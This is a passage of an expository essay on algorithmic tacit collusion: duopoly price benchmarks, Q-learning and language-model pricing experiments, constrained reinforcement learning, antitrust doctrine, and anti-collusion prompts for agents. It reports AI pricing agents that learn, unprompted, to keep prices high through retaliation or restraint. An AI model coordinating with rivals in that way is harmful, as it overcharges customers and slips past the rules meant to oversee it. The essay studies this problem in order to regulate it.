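# Can a ban on tacit coordination be written as a constraint that learning agents obey?

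## What tacit coordination is and how learning agents arrive at it

Tacit coordination occurs when agents reach a jointly profitable pattern of behaviour by observing and adapting to one another, without any agreement or messages between them. In markets, economists call it tacit collusion. For example, sellers who have each noticed that their price cuts lead rivals to cut prices too may all stop cutting, and customers then pay more than they would under competition. In explicit collusion, sellers reach the same result by agreement, such as by emailing each other a minimum price and keeping to it. Antitrust law mostly targets such agreements and leaves parallel pricing alone.

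Many sellers are now programs that learn from market data, and such a program can end up coordinating with its rivals without being told to. Its owner or a regulator could forbid this only if someone can write the ban as a rule that software can follow, which requires a clear idea of what the forbidden behaviour is. That behaviour is easiest to study in markets with two sellers, where one can calculate exactly what competition and collusion would look like.

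### Two sellers who never speak

Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) begins with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern, consider raising their prices together, and drop the plan because price-fixing is illegal. Suppose instead that the two never meet, and that each posts a price every round, sees the other's price, and counts the profit.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied such a pair in a market that later experimenters have reused many times. If the sellers charge $p_1$ and $p_2$, the first one sells

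$$q_1 = 100 \cdot \frac{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25}}{e^{(2-p_1)/0.25} + e^{(2-p_2)/0.25} + 1}$$

units, and the second sells the matching amount. This is logit demand. One can read it as 100 potential buyers dividing themselves between the first product, the second, and buying nothing. The 2 is the quality of each product. The lone 1 in the denominator stands for the outside option of buying nothing, which has quality 0. The 0.25 measures how different buyers find the two products; if it were close to zero, nearly everyone would go to whichever seller was cheaper. Each unit costs 1 to make, so a seller's profit is $(p-1)$ times the units it sells.

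The competitive price is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a single round (the one-round Nash equilibrium). A seller that raises its price slightly earns a little more on each unit it still sells but loses the margin on the buyers who leave. In this market the two effects balance when the margin equals 0.25 divided by the fraction of buyers who do not buy from that seller. This happens at a price of 1.473, where each seller serves 47.1 of the 100 buyers and has a margin of 0.25 / 0.529 = 0.473. Each seller then earns 22.29. A seller that changes its price alone earns less, about 20.9 at a price of 1.60 and about 21.8 at 1.40.

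The monopoly price maximises the sellers' combined profit. A single owner of both products would lose sales only when buyers leave altogether, not when they switch from one product to the other. The margin therefore equals 0.25 divided by the fraction who buy nothing. At the monopoly price of 1.925, that fraction is 0.270, the margin is 0.925, and each seller earns 33.75 on 36.5 units. Garra (2026) uses the same two price benchmarks in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*.

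Any price above the competitive one is supracompetitive. Researchers express how far above on two scales:

$$\text{price index} = \frac{\bar p - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} \qquad\qquad \text{profit gain} = \frac{\bar\pi - 22.29}{33.75 - 22.29}$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average price and $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per seller. Both scales run from 0 at the competitive benchmark to 1 at the monopoly benchmark, but they rise at different rates in between. Above the monopoly price, the price scale keeps rising while the profit scale falls.

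| Prices of the two sellers | Profits | Price index | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 and 1.473 (competitive) | 22.29 and 22.29 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 and 1.70 | 30.42 and 30.42 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 and 1.925 (monopoly) | 33.75 and 33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.66 and 1.925 (one undercuts) | 41.17 and 20.08 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 2.40 and 2.40 | 20.14 and 20.14 | 2.05 | −0.19 |

When the price is halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, the sellers already earn 71 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring. At a price of 2.40, so many buyers have stopped buying that the sellers earn less than they would by competing, while customers pay more than a monopolist would charge. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) reports this outcome in markets where all four sellers ran OpenAI's small model gpt-5-nano. Judged by profit gain alone, those markets would have looked competitive,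 because prices had risen above the monopoly level.

The fourth row shows why high prices are fragile. When a rival charges 1.925, a seller earns the most in a single round by charging about 1.66. Its profit is then 41.17 instead of 33.75, and the rival's falls to 20.08. If the sellers met only once, both would see this and would not keep to the monopoly price.

They meet again, though, and that changes the sum. Say each seller charges 1.925 as long as both have always done so, and goes to 1.473 for good after any cut. This is a version of what economists call grim trigger. The threat is believable, since at 1.473 neither seller gains by moving alone. Let the discount factor δ be the value today of one unit of profit in the next round. A seller that never cuts earns 33.75 in every round, a stream worth 33.75/(1−δ). A seller that cuts earns 41.17 once and 22.29 ever after, worth 41.17 + 22.29·δ/(1−δ).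 Holding the price is at least as good as cutting when

$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.29} = \frac{7.42}{18.88} \approx 0.39.$$

The undercutter gains 7.42 once and loses 11.46 in every later round, so a seller need not be very patient to keep the shared price. Calvano and colleagues put the minimum discount factor for this market at about 0.40. Lower shared prices require less patience, and the same calculation for a shared price of 1.70 gives a minimum of about 0.17.

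Permanent punishment is the extreme case of a reward-punishment strategy, which keeps prices high while rivals do and cuts them for a time after a rival undercuts. Two sellers can arrive at such a pair of strategies without communicating. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, describes two firms that each decide independently to answer a price cut with a deeper one. Once both are aware of the pattern, neither has a reason to cut first. If the sellers are patient enough, any price between the competitive and the monopoly level can hold, including the competitive price. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, point out that repeated-game theory establishes which outcomes adaptive sellers could sustain, but not which one they will reach. Finding that out requires running the learning agents and observing the prices they set.

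### Learning by trial and error

The experiment of Calvano and colleagues is the historical starting point. Their sellers used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. A situation here was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 permitted prices, running from a little below the competitive level to a little above the monopoly one, there were 225 situations and 15 possible actions in each, so each seller kept a table of 3,375 numbers. After every round it revised one of them:

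$$\text{new estimate} = (1-\alpha)\cdot\text{old estimate} + \alpha\cdot\big(\text{profit this round} + \delta\cdot\text{best estimate in the situation that follows}\big)$$

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest experience gets. The last term accounts for future results, so a price that earns well now but leads to poor prospects ends up with a low estimate. At first the sellers picked prices at random, but over time they experimented less and more often chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand or costs, no instruction to cooperate, and no way to communicate except through prices.

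The experimenters ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of settings. They stopped a session once neither seller's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 rounds, which typically took about 850,000 rounds. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and speed of experimentation, the average profit gain was between 0.70 and 0.90. For the combination they examined most closely, it was 0.85 with two sellers, 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Both sellers often settled on a price of 1.78, which is 0.68 on the price index.

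High prices alone do not establish coordination, as the same paper insists. Two badly trained programs might sit at 1.78 because neither has discovered that 1.61 would earn more. So the experimenters first removed the conditions under which punishment could work. Sellers with no memory of past prices came out close to competitive. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, just under the threshold worked out above, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and the coarse price grid could account for most of that. (It crept up again at still lower values, which the authors put down to a side effect on the speed of learning.)

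After each pair of sellers had settled, the experimenters forced one to undercut the other for a single round, at the price most profitable for that round. The other seller, still following what it had learned, cut its own price in the next round, and both returned to their earlier prices over the following five to seven rounds. This punishment was in the tables the sellers had learned, though nobody had programmed it. The responding seller dropped its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, or some 13 percent, whatever the size of the original deviation. After small deviations, both sellers priced below the deviation itself, which is hard to explain as a drift back to a resting point. In more than 95 percent of cases, the cut left the deviating seller worse off over time.

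Researchers dispute how far this result generalizes. According to Lee's review of the objections, Abada and Lambin, and den Boer and colleagues, attribute seemingly collusive prices to too little experimentation, while Asker and colleagues find that whether prices end up competitive or high depends on whether the program also learns from prices it did not try. Results also vary with the learning method. Bichler and colleagues matched seven standard learners against each other in a market with identical products, including methods designed to keep regret low (regret is what an agent forgoes by not playing a better alternative). Most pairs ended near the competitive price, but one method, UCB, stayed near the price ceiling when it played against itself. The forced-deviation test is good evidence that Q-learners in the original market coordinated in the full sense, with rewards and punishments,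 but it is not evidence that learning in itself leads to such coordination.

What the sellers learned was also largely a convention with one specific rival, though they could form another with a new one. When Calvano and colleagues matched trained sellers with new partners, the profit gain dropped from 0.85 to about 0.20, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

### Pricing by language model

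A shop that trains an agent over hundreds of thousands of rounds could lose money for a long time. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, asked whether agents that don't need such training would also coordinate tacitly. They first posted the paper in January 2024, and an abstract appeared in the proceedings of the 2026 ACM Conference on Economics and Computation.

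A language-model agent is a large language model that chooses actions, here prices, in response to a written prompt. Each round, the experimenters' program sends the model a new prompt with the goal, the unit cost and a price above which no customer would buy. The prompt also lists both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds and the agent's own sales and profits. Because the model has no memory between calls, the prompt includes two short files of plans and insights that the model wrote in the previous round. The model replies with its reasoning, new versions of both files, and a price. The prompt doesn't include the demand formula or indicate that the rival is a machine.

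Each run simulated the duopoly described above for 300 rounds. The experimenters used GPT-4 because it was the only one of five candidate models that reliably found the best price when it had no competitor. They wrote two versions of the instructions, both of which made long-run profit the top priority and told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first, P1, added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, P2, allowed risky or aggressive options for gathering data and reminded the agent that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". The experimenters did 21 runs with each version, giving both sellers the same instructions.

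Over the last 50 rounds, agents with either prompt set supracompetitive prices. Under P2 the average price was 1.689, or 0.48 on the price index, with a profit gain of 0.55. Under P1 prices were much higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and combined profits came close to the monopoly level. When asked directly whether a lower price sells more, agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20, so the reminder in P2 changed how they used this knowledge rather than supplying it.

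To find out why prices stayed up, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' plans. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences mentioned a price war, but nearly all of those were about avoiding one, and P1 agents wrote more of them. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers rewound each of the 42 runs to an early round, replaced one agent's plans with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war, emptied its insights file, and let it set a price again. They did this with three such sentences, for each agent, at each of rounds 2 to 13, for a total of 3,024 trials. Prices were 0.039 higher on average, a little under a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. The effect was larger for P2 agents (0.058) than for P1 agents (0.020), as expected if P1 agents were already inclined to avoid price wars. Advice to undercut, again with the insights file emptied, lowered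 prices by 0.038. Because the two kinds of advice moved prices in opposite directions, emptying the file cannot fully explain the changes.

The evidence of actual punishment is weaker here than for Q-learning. In a regression on the later rounds, a P1 agent matched only about a tenth of any change in its rival's price from the round before, and a P2 agent about a fiftieth. At those rates, if a rival cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66, the agent would cut its own by less than 0.03 in the next round, far too little to make the undercut a mistake. The regression is a linear average over mostly small price changes, so it may well understate the response to a large one. Still, the results are consistent with agents keeping prices high because they expect retaliation when they plan, whether or not much retaliation would come.

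Patience also affects prompted agents differently from Q-learners. A low discount factor nearly eliminated coordination among Q-learners. But when Fish and colleagues rewrote P2 to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, the average price over 12 runs was practically unchanged at 1.685, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often than before. The discount factor is a number in the Q-learning update, whereas a prompted agent only reads a sentence about discounting, so we can infer little about its behavior from the threshold of 0.39.

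These results have held up unevenly across models. A rerun of P1 in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship, gave an average price of 1.79 and an average profit of 27.19, or 0.70 on the price index but only 0.43 in profit gain. Two sellers who both held their price at 1.79 would have earned about 32.5 each, so prices must have varied a good deal between sellers, rounds or runs. Garra repeated the original experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and found the same gap between the two prompts at a lower level, with 76 percent of P1 runs ending above the competitive price, against 29 percent of P2 runs. In Lee's four-seller markets, where every seller ran the same inexpensive model, the profit gain was 0.79 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.72 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 0.24 for a DeepSeek model. The agent's setup also matters. Bichler and colleagues found high prices when agents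 named one price each round from a raw price history, and prices near the competitive level when agents worked from summaries and revised their pricing only every 25 or 50 rounds.

The behaviour also appears in auctions. Fish and colleagues ran repeated auctions between two agents of the same kind, which valued the item equally. Competition should drive bids up to that value and leave the bidders no profit. When the prompt mentioned the advantage of low payments, each bidder kept on average 11.5 percent of the item's value as profit.

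### What it would mean to forbid it

Engineers have a standard way to make a learning agent respect a limit. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out. The agent's way of choosing actions, its policy π, should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

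The agent must maximise expected reward while keeping an expected cost within a bound. In each round $t$ the agent is in a situation $s_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. The function $r$ gives the reward, which for a seller is profit, and γ is the discount factor, written δ above. The function $c$ gives the cost, which measures whatever the designer wants to limit, and $d$ is the bound the designer sets. Many training methods turn the bound into a penalty. The agent then maximises $r - \lambda c$, and the weight λ rises while the expected cost is above the bound and falls while it is below. A stricter form of the constraint keeps the cost under its limit in every round.

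All of these methods take $c$ as given. That is reasonable in the cases the survey describes, where a car can measure its distance to the car in front, a robot arm can measure the force in its joints, and a designer can set a limit for each. For coordination, someone would have to specify what to measure.

A constraint could penalise the price itself, for every cent above 1.473. The designer would then have to know the competitive price, which in a real market depends on costs and on demand that nobody observes directly. The constraint would also penalise a seller that charges 1.60 out of inexperience, with no rival coordinating with it. Another option is to penalise retaliation, which kept the Q-learners' prices up. But a seller that cares only about the current round also cuts its price when a rival does. If the rival has just gone from 1.925 to 1.66, the most profitable one-round reply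 is about 1.55. Q-learners that had settled at 1.78 answered an undercut with about 1.54. A seller that cared only about the current round would have answered the most profitable one-round undercut of that price with about 1.53, so in that round the punishment and the competitive response are nearly the same price.

Dorner proposes to distinguish punitive price cuts from ordinary ones by asking whether the cut loses the seller money in the short run, but grants that punishment without such a loss can sometimes be enough to keep prices high. In that case, one would have to look for sellers that decline to undercut even though it would be profitable today. Penalizing that restraint would penalize looking ahead, which sellers do for many reasons.

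As written, $c$ depends on one agent's situation and action in one round, but coordination is a pattern across rounds and sellers. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes costs that apply to a whole sequence of actions. It also describes methods that infer an unstated constraint from the behavior of experts who already obey it, because in many real tasks people cannot specify the constraint mathematically. To infer a ban on coordination, these methods would need records of sellers known not to be coordinating, and identifying those sellers requires the missing definition of coordination.

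The researchers who produced the evidence do not share a definition of collusion either. Calvano and colleagues use the word only for high prices sustained by rewards and punishments. Fish and colleagues adopt a deliberately broad definition from Abada and co-authors, who think it is too early to attempt a precise one. It covers supracompetitive outcomes that learning algorithms produce without human design. Two sellers stuck at a price of 1.78 because neither has learned to undercut would violate a constraint based on this broad definition, but not one based on Calvano and colleagues' definition.

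## The case that no workable rule can be written

Lawyers were arguing over what exactly to forbid long before programs set prices. In 1962 Donald Turner, an American antitrust scholar, asked what a court could order sellers to do if it found them keeping prices high merely by watching one another, and he concluded that it could order nothing sensible. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* (1996) described his approach as still influential.

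### An order that no seller could follow

Turner began with how a price cut affects rivals, and *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (Sethi, 2026) restates the arithmetic. If one of a hundred equal sellers cuts its price and doubles its sales, it takes a ninety-ninth of each rival's business, which hardly anyone will notice. In a market with three sellers, the same move takes half of each rival's business, and both are bound to react. Any sensible seller in the small market considers that reaction before cutting its price. Turner held that this seller, just like the seller among a hundred, is choosing the most profitable price given everything it knows, with its rivals' reactions as one more factor to consider.

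To obey an order to stop coordinating, a seller would have to set its price as though its rivals would not react, while knowing that they will. Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, wrote in 1988 that it was "close to impossible" to devise a remedy that courts could enforce.

A court could also order sellers to stop showing their prices, so that rivals cannot follow them. Sethi recounts a case about petrol stations on Martha's Vineyard, where prices averaged 56 cents a gallon more than on Cape Cod. The owners asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the court agreed that this would be absurd, since drivers read the same signs. A court could instead set the price itself, but that would be price regulation, because a judge would have to work out the right price for petrol on an island and revise it whenever costs changed.

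Someone writing a constraint for a pricing program faces the same choice between forbidding attention to rivals and regulating the price.

### Why courts look for an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American statute of 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Courts read those words as requiring an agreement, which they describe in phrases such as "a meeting of minds". Taken literally, these phrases fit tacit coordination quite well. Turner granted that people can agree by actions as well as by words, but he objected to the consequences of punishing such agreements. Page, in *Communication and Concerted Action*, finds courts notably vague about what makes conduct concerted.

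In practice, courts look for evidence that the sellers communicated. Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives an economist's justification for this. Sellers sustain a high price through their plans for responding to one another, but those plans are in managers' heads. Outsiders see only prices, which are ambiguous. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same day, one may have invited the other to follow, or the wholesale price may have gone up for both.

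Convicting firms on such evidence would lead honest competitors to avoid changing prices in parallel. When costs fell for everyone, for example, one firm might delay its price cut to avoid moving at the same time as its rival. It would also weaken deterrence, because a firm that risks conviction whether or not it colludes has less reason to avoid colluding.

Communication is a better signal because competitors seldom need to tell each other their prices. In September 1974 John Foley, who ran a property agency in Maryland, gave a dinner for nine leading local agents and announced that he was raising his commission from six to seven percent. Many of the guests did the same over the following months, and a court convicted them. Harrington points out that a competitor might have good reason to announce a price rise publicly, but would hardly have good reason to announce it at a private dinner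 for its rivals. Forbidding such a dinner therefore does customers no harm.

### Two replies to Turner

Richard Posner, a law professor and later a judge, answered Turner in 1969 by comparing tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement offering ten dollars for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without speaking to the owner, and the law treats the result as a contract. Similarly, a seller makes an offer by restricting its output, and rivals accept by restricting theirs.

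Posner thought that parallel prices alone prove nothing. If the raw material for widgets becomes more expensive, all widget makers will raise their prices, each aware that the others are doing so, and no one has restrained trade. A court would need economic evidence of a move from competitive towards monopoly pricing. Hylton describes Posner's 1969 article as a call for more aggressive enforcement based on circumstantial evidence, and contrasts it with Posner's 2015 opinion in a case about text-message prices. In that opinion, Posner wrote that a firm may lawfully raise its price counting on competitors to follow, so long as the firms have not communicated about it.

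Louis Kaplow, a Harvard legal scholar and economist, also criticizes the communication requirement. He doubts that anyone can clearly define the forbidden kind of communication, because people can communicate in so many ways, including through prices. He also finds it odd to punish sellers heavily for aids to coordination while leaving the coordination itself lawful. In what he calls the paradox of proof, few sellers, similar products and visible prices make coordination more likely but a secret meeting less necessary. A court that insists on an agreement will therefore find its economic evidence least helpful in the markets where customers are most at risk. Kaplow sees this as a reason to look for the coordination directly.

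Posner and Kaplow make a good case that tacit coordination is real conduct and that economists can sometimes detect it. Turner's question about the remedy is harder to answer. A seller threatened with a fine has to guess what a court will later infer from its prices, but a constraint on a pricing program must be something the program or its owner can check before posting a price.

### Inspecting the pricing rule

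Harrington argues that courts require evidence of communication because they cannot see a manager's plan. A pricing program's plan, however, is in its code, which someone can read, or they can run a copy of the program under invented market conditions and record the prices it sets. Under his proposal, the law could therefore forbid pricing rules with certain properties, whatever anyone intended or said. This would also answer Breyer's objection, because a programmer can write software that excludes particular kinds of response to rivals.

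Harrington would ban pricing programs that base their prices on how rivals will respond. A program could still use rivals' past prices to estimate demand, and even forecast their current prices, but it could not raise its price on condition that rivals follow, or hold its price because they would retaliate against a cut. He expects such a ban to do little damage because the benefits of automated pricing don't require influencing what rivals charge. They come from better estimates of demand, quick adjustment to changing conditions, and prices tailored to customers.

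How easily an inspector can test for the property depends on the program. Some programs estimate demand in one module and choose a price in another, and an inspector can check whether the second module takes rivals' reactions into account. Harrington notes that the programs of this type in the research literature do not take them into account. A Q-learner's table is readable if it is small. In an early experiment by Calvano and co-authors, with two prices, each seller's table held eight numbers. Harrington reports that the sellers learned to price low whatever had happened before in 18.3 percent of cases, to use a one-period punishment in 43 percent, and to use grim trigger in 9.2 percent. In the later experiment, with fifteen prices, each table held thousands of numbers. With a deep neural network, reading the code reveals almost nothing, so the inspector has to replay the program and change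 only the rivals' prices. Even then, a program that keeps learning may no longer follow the rule it used when customers were overcharged.

Harrington left open which properties to ban and outlined a research programme to find out. Researchers would simulate markets in which learning programs sometimes end up at high prices and sometimes at competitive ones. They would look for properties of the pricing rules that appear in the high-price runs only. Then they would run the simulations again with those properties forbidden, to see whether high prices became rarer and competitive prices stayed as they were. To score a candidate ban, he borrows a ratio from Kaplow:

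$$LR = \frac{\Pr(\text{the ban covers the rule} \mid \text{the rule is collusive})}{\Pr(\text{the ban covers the rule} \mid \text{the rule is competitive})}$$

Suppose a ban covers 80% of collusive rules and 4% of competitive ones, a ratio of 20. A high ratio is not enough to make a ban work, since one that covers 2% of collusive rules and no competitive ones has an infinite ratio but almost no effect.

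His example of a candidate is price matching, where a program sets its price, or its price change, equal to a rival's. Known cartels have often matched prices. In standard models of competition, a seller also follows its rival's price, but only partly, so a 10 percent change in the rival's price might lead to a 5 percent change in its own.

The duopoly described earlier allows a rough test of this idea. If the rival cuts its price by about 10 percent, from 1.78 to 1.61, a seller that cares only about the current round cuts its own by about 5 percent. The Q-learners cut theirs by 13 percent. A ban on exact matching would not have covered their response, but a replay would still have exposed them, because the response was far stronger than a competitive one. However, the inspector needs the demand curve to know how strong a competitive response should be. Harrington presented price matching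 only as an illustration, and on this evidence a useful ban would have to be broader and would need more information to apply.

### Three definitions of the forbidden thing

A rule has to specify what it forbids, and participants in the debate have so far proposed three candidates: an agreement, a reward-punishment strategy, and a high price.

An agreement is easiest to recognise when sellers hide messages in their actions. In American auctions of radio spectrum in the 1990s, the bidder Omnipoint sometimes chose the last three digits of a bid to match the number of another licence, to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. Those digits added at most 999 dollars to bids of over two million dollars. A rule against messages would cover a program that learned to do this, but not the Q-learners or the language-model agents of the earlier experiments, which influenced each other only through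 their prices. Harrington doubts that courts would ever find a meeting of minds between two programs, and their owners, who chose the programs independently, had none either. The definition also covers promises that are not kept. Two firms that exchange promises to raise prices break the law even if only one of them does so. Harrington defends that result because such promises almost never benefit customers.

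Harrington defines collusion as the use of reward-punishment strategies, which covers the Q-learners. But competition can look similar. Dorner observes that most fully competitive markets show some punishment of this kind, since sellers reach the competitive price by undercutting one another. A seller may also follow its rival's price closely without colluding. If a rival with better information about demand raises its price, a competitor that learns from the increase will raise its own price by more than a static model predicts.

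The more damaging problem is that this definition leaves out high prices that sellers sustain without ever carrying out a punishment. Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026) prove in *Learning to Charge More* that Q-learners can settle permanently on such prices. Their sellers experiment for a limited time, choosing prices with higher estimates more often, and afterwards always charge the price with the highest estimate. Suppose that every estimate starts at zero and that, by chance, all the sellers charge the same high price in every round of the experimental phase. The estimate for that price rises above zero while the others stay at zero, so the sellers keep charging it forever once experimentation ends.

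Undercutting would be profitable, at least for a round, but the table still values it at zero because no seller has tried it. The proof requires only that the price be profitable, not that it be high. The same accident can therefore lock sellers into the competitive price, so the price customers pay depends on luck during experimentation.

The result establishes that this can happen and gives a minimum probability for it, but does not show that it happens often. At the start all estimates are equal and every price is equally likely, so with two sellers and fifteen prices the chance that both pick one particular price in the first round is 1 in 225, and they need more luck in the rounds that follow. Chica and colleagues also describe tables under which the learned strategy does punish, including grim trigger. They grant that the lock-in is only "spurious" collusion by the standard of Calvano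 and co-authors, which requires rewards and punishments. Someone who wants to forbid a kind of conduct can let the sellers go on that basis, but someone who wants to protect customers cannot, because customers pay the high price either way.

Spurious collusion also complicates Harrington's research programme, which sorts simulated runs by whether prices ended up high. If some of those prices are high only by accident of how the agents learned, the properties the runs share will reflect both the agents' strategies and what they failed to learn.

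Language-model agents fall outside the second definition for another reason. Fish and co-authors found that the agents matched, on average, a tenth or less of a rival's price change, whereas a competitive seller in the duopoly would match about 40 percent. Unless the agents respond much more strongly to large cuts than that average suggests, a replay would show no punishment.

The remaining option is to define coordination by the high price itself, which is what customers care about, but this definition catches too many accidents. Sethi recounts how two booksellers on Amazon came to offer a biology textbook for over 23 million dollars. One program set its price at 1.27059 times the other's price from the day before, and the other set its price at 0.99830 times the first one's, so the price rose by about 27 percent with every cycle. Neither seller gained from this, and no buyer paid the price.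 Harrington mentions programs that ignore competitors when estimating demand and arrive at supracompetitive prices because their model of the market is wrong. A high price can also result when one seller exploits a rival that learns by keeping its regret low, a case covered in a later section.

A price test misses coordination on other things, such as quality, capacity or territory. After a 1996 statute opened local telephone markets in the United States to competition, plaintiffs alleged that the regional companies were staying out of one another's areas, each expecting the others to do the same. If only one company sells in an area, the price it would choose by itself is already the monopoly price, so a test that compares its actual price with that benchmark finds no violation.

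### The same skill in a good cause

Even a perfect definition of coordination would also cover desirable cooperation. Dorner describes collusion as an antisocial form of cooperation and lists the obstacles to cooperation between AI systems: they must understand one another, communicate, make commitments, and do without the norms and institutions that help people cooperate. Researchers are working to remove these obstacles so that AI systems can avoid damaging conflicts with each other and with people. Progress on any of these obstacles would also make it easier for pricing programs to collude.

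Harmful and beneficial cooperation can rely on the same strategy. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other side did last. It keeps prices high when two sellers use it, and it preserves fish when two fishing boats use it to limit their catch. An inspector who saw only the agents' choices and payoffs could not tell these cases apart, because they differ in how they affect people outside the game. Customers lose from the sellers' restraint, while hardly anyone loses from the fishermen's. A workable ban would have to refer to those outsiders, or apply only in settings where someone has already decided that cooperation is harmful.

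Antitrust law handles the problem by judgement. Since the 1890s, American courts have distinguished restraints that serve only to end competition from those that support a useful transaction, such as a promise by business partners to devote all their effort to the shared firm. Judges decide such cases by asking what the restraint is for and how it affects the market, which is difficult to express as a penalty on an agent's next move.

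### The view that no rule is needed

Some writers would not write a rule yet because they think the problem is too rare. The economist Ulrich Schwalbe concluded in 2018 that algorithmic collusion was much harder to achieve than lawyers assumed, and in 2019 the French and German competition authorities questioned whether simulations said much about real markets. Dorner agreed in 2021 that it was probably too early to change the law for self-learning programs, and suggested watching for warning signs. Harrington had already argued that waiting would force judges to improvise a doctrine under pressure, and that their mistakes would persist as precedent. He also found little reassurance in how slowly the programs learn. His two-price Q-learners needed 165,000 rounds on average, but that takes only 115 days if prices change every minute.

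These doubts are weaker now, because the language-model agents needed no training period and there is some evidence from real markets. Sethi cites a study by Assad and co-authors of German petrol stations in places with only two stations within a kilometre of each other. Prices did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but average margins rose by 29 percent when both did. We would expect this if the programs were softening competition, but not if each had merely become better at judging demand. The result does not show whether the programs had learned to punish or had just stopped undercutting.

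Others hold that the conduct is lawful and should remain so. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting head of the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed a test that replaces the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". Under this test, a program may look at rivals' prices and consider how they will react if a person may do so. By the same reasoning, no court would stop two petrol station owners from buying binoculars to read each other's signs.

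Sethi replies that binoculars only gather information, while a pricing program also contains the rule for using it. A court can examine that rule, which addresses the ambiguity of the evidence, and can order the owner to change it without hiding or setting prices. Sethi thinks the features that make a program collusive are entirely separate from those that make it efficient, so customers would lose nothing from a ban. Sethi therefore concludes that the existing ban on agreements already covers programs that coordinate tacitly.

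This answers Ohlhausen well, since nobody can inspect Bob's thoughts. But it depends heavily on the separation between collusive and efficient features, which Harrington offered as a first impression for his research programme to check. For programs with hand-written rules, Sethi would have experts check whether the price depends on a rival's behaviour, on the grounds that competitive sellers take the market price as given. That holds for one seller among a hundred, but in a market with two, the competitive price also moves with the rival's. An expert who found that dependence in the code would still have to decide how much to allow.

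## Telling agents in words not to coordinate

The simplest proposal lets the agent decide what counts as collusion. The owner of a language-model agent can add a sentence to its prompt, such as "avoid collusion with competitors", without defining collusion or knowing the competitive price. Q-learners cannot use such a sentence, because they learn only from numbers. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about cartels and antitrust law, so they may be able to apply a general rule to cases the owner never thought of, such as rivals dividing up territories instead of raising prices.

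Wording clearly affects the prices these agents set. Fish and colleagues got very different prices from two sets of instructions, neither of which mentioned collusion. But when experimenters added an explicit ban, some found no reliable effect, some found prices close to cost, and others found higher prices than before.

### A written constitution and a schedule of fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared a written ban with enforced penalties. Their sellers choose quantities instead of prices, which economists call Cournot competition. Two firms can each make up to 100 units per round, divided as they like between products A and B. The price of each product depends on the total quantity $Q$ that the two firms make of it:

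$$P = 100 - \frac{Q}{2}$$

One firm makes product A for \$40 a unit and product B for \$50, and the other has the opposite costs. In the one-round Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 46.7 units of its cheaper product and 26.7 of the other, and both products sell for \$63.33. A single owner of both firms would have each make 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other, and would sell both products at \$70. The firms can therefore coordinate by dividing the market, with each leaving one product to its rival.

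The experimenters looked for market division with two measures. Concentration is the sum of the squared market shares for a product, which is 0.5 when the firms split it equally and 1 when one firm makes all of it. Specialisation is the standard deviation of a firm's output across the two products, divided by the mean. It is 0 for a firm that makes equal amounts and 1 for a firm that makes only one product. At the competitive quantities, concentration is 0.54 and specialisation 0.27. The "excess" is the proportion by which a run exceeds these values, and it determines the run's collusion tier:

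| Tier | Excess specialisation | Excess concentration | Or both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | 0 or less | and 0 or less | |
| 1, mild | above 0 | or above 0 | |
| 2, moderate | above 0.25 | or above 0.15 | |
| 3, strong | above 0.75 | or above 0.50 | above 0.50 and 0.30 |
| 4, severe | above 1.50 | or above 0.80 | above 1.0 and 0.50 |

Complete market division gives excesses of 2.67 and 0.86, so it counts as severe on either measure.

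In one condition the agents had no rule. In another, their prompts contained an anti-collusion "constitution", which banned coordinating quantities, dividing the market and restricting output. It also warned that someone might be monitoring their decisions, but agents faced no penalty for breaking the rules.

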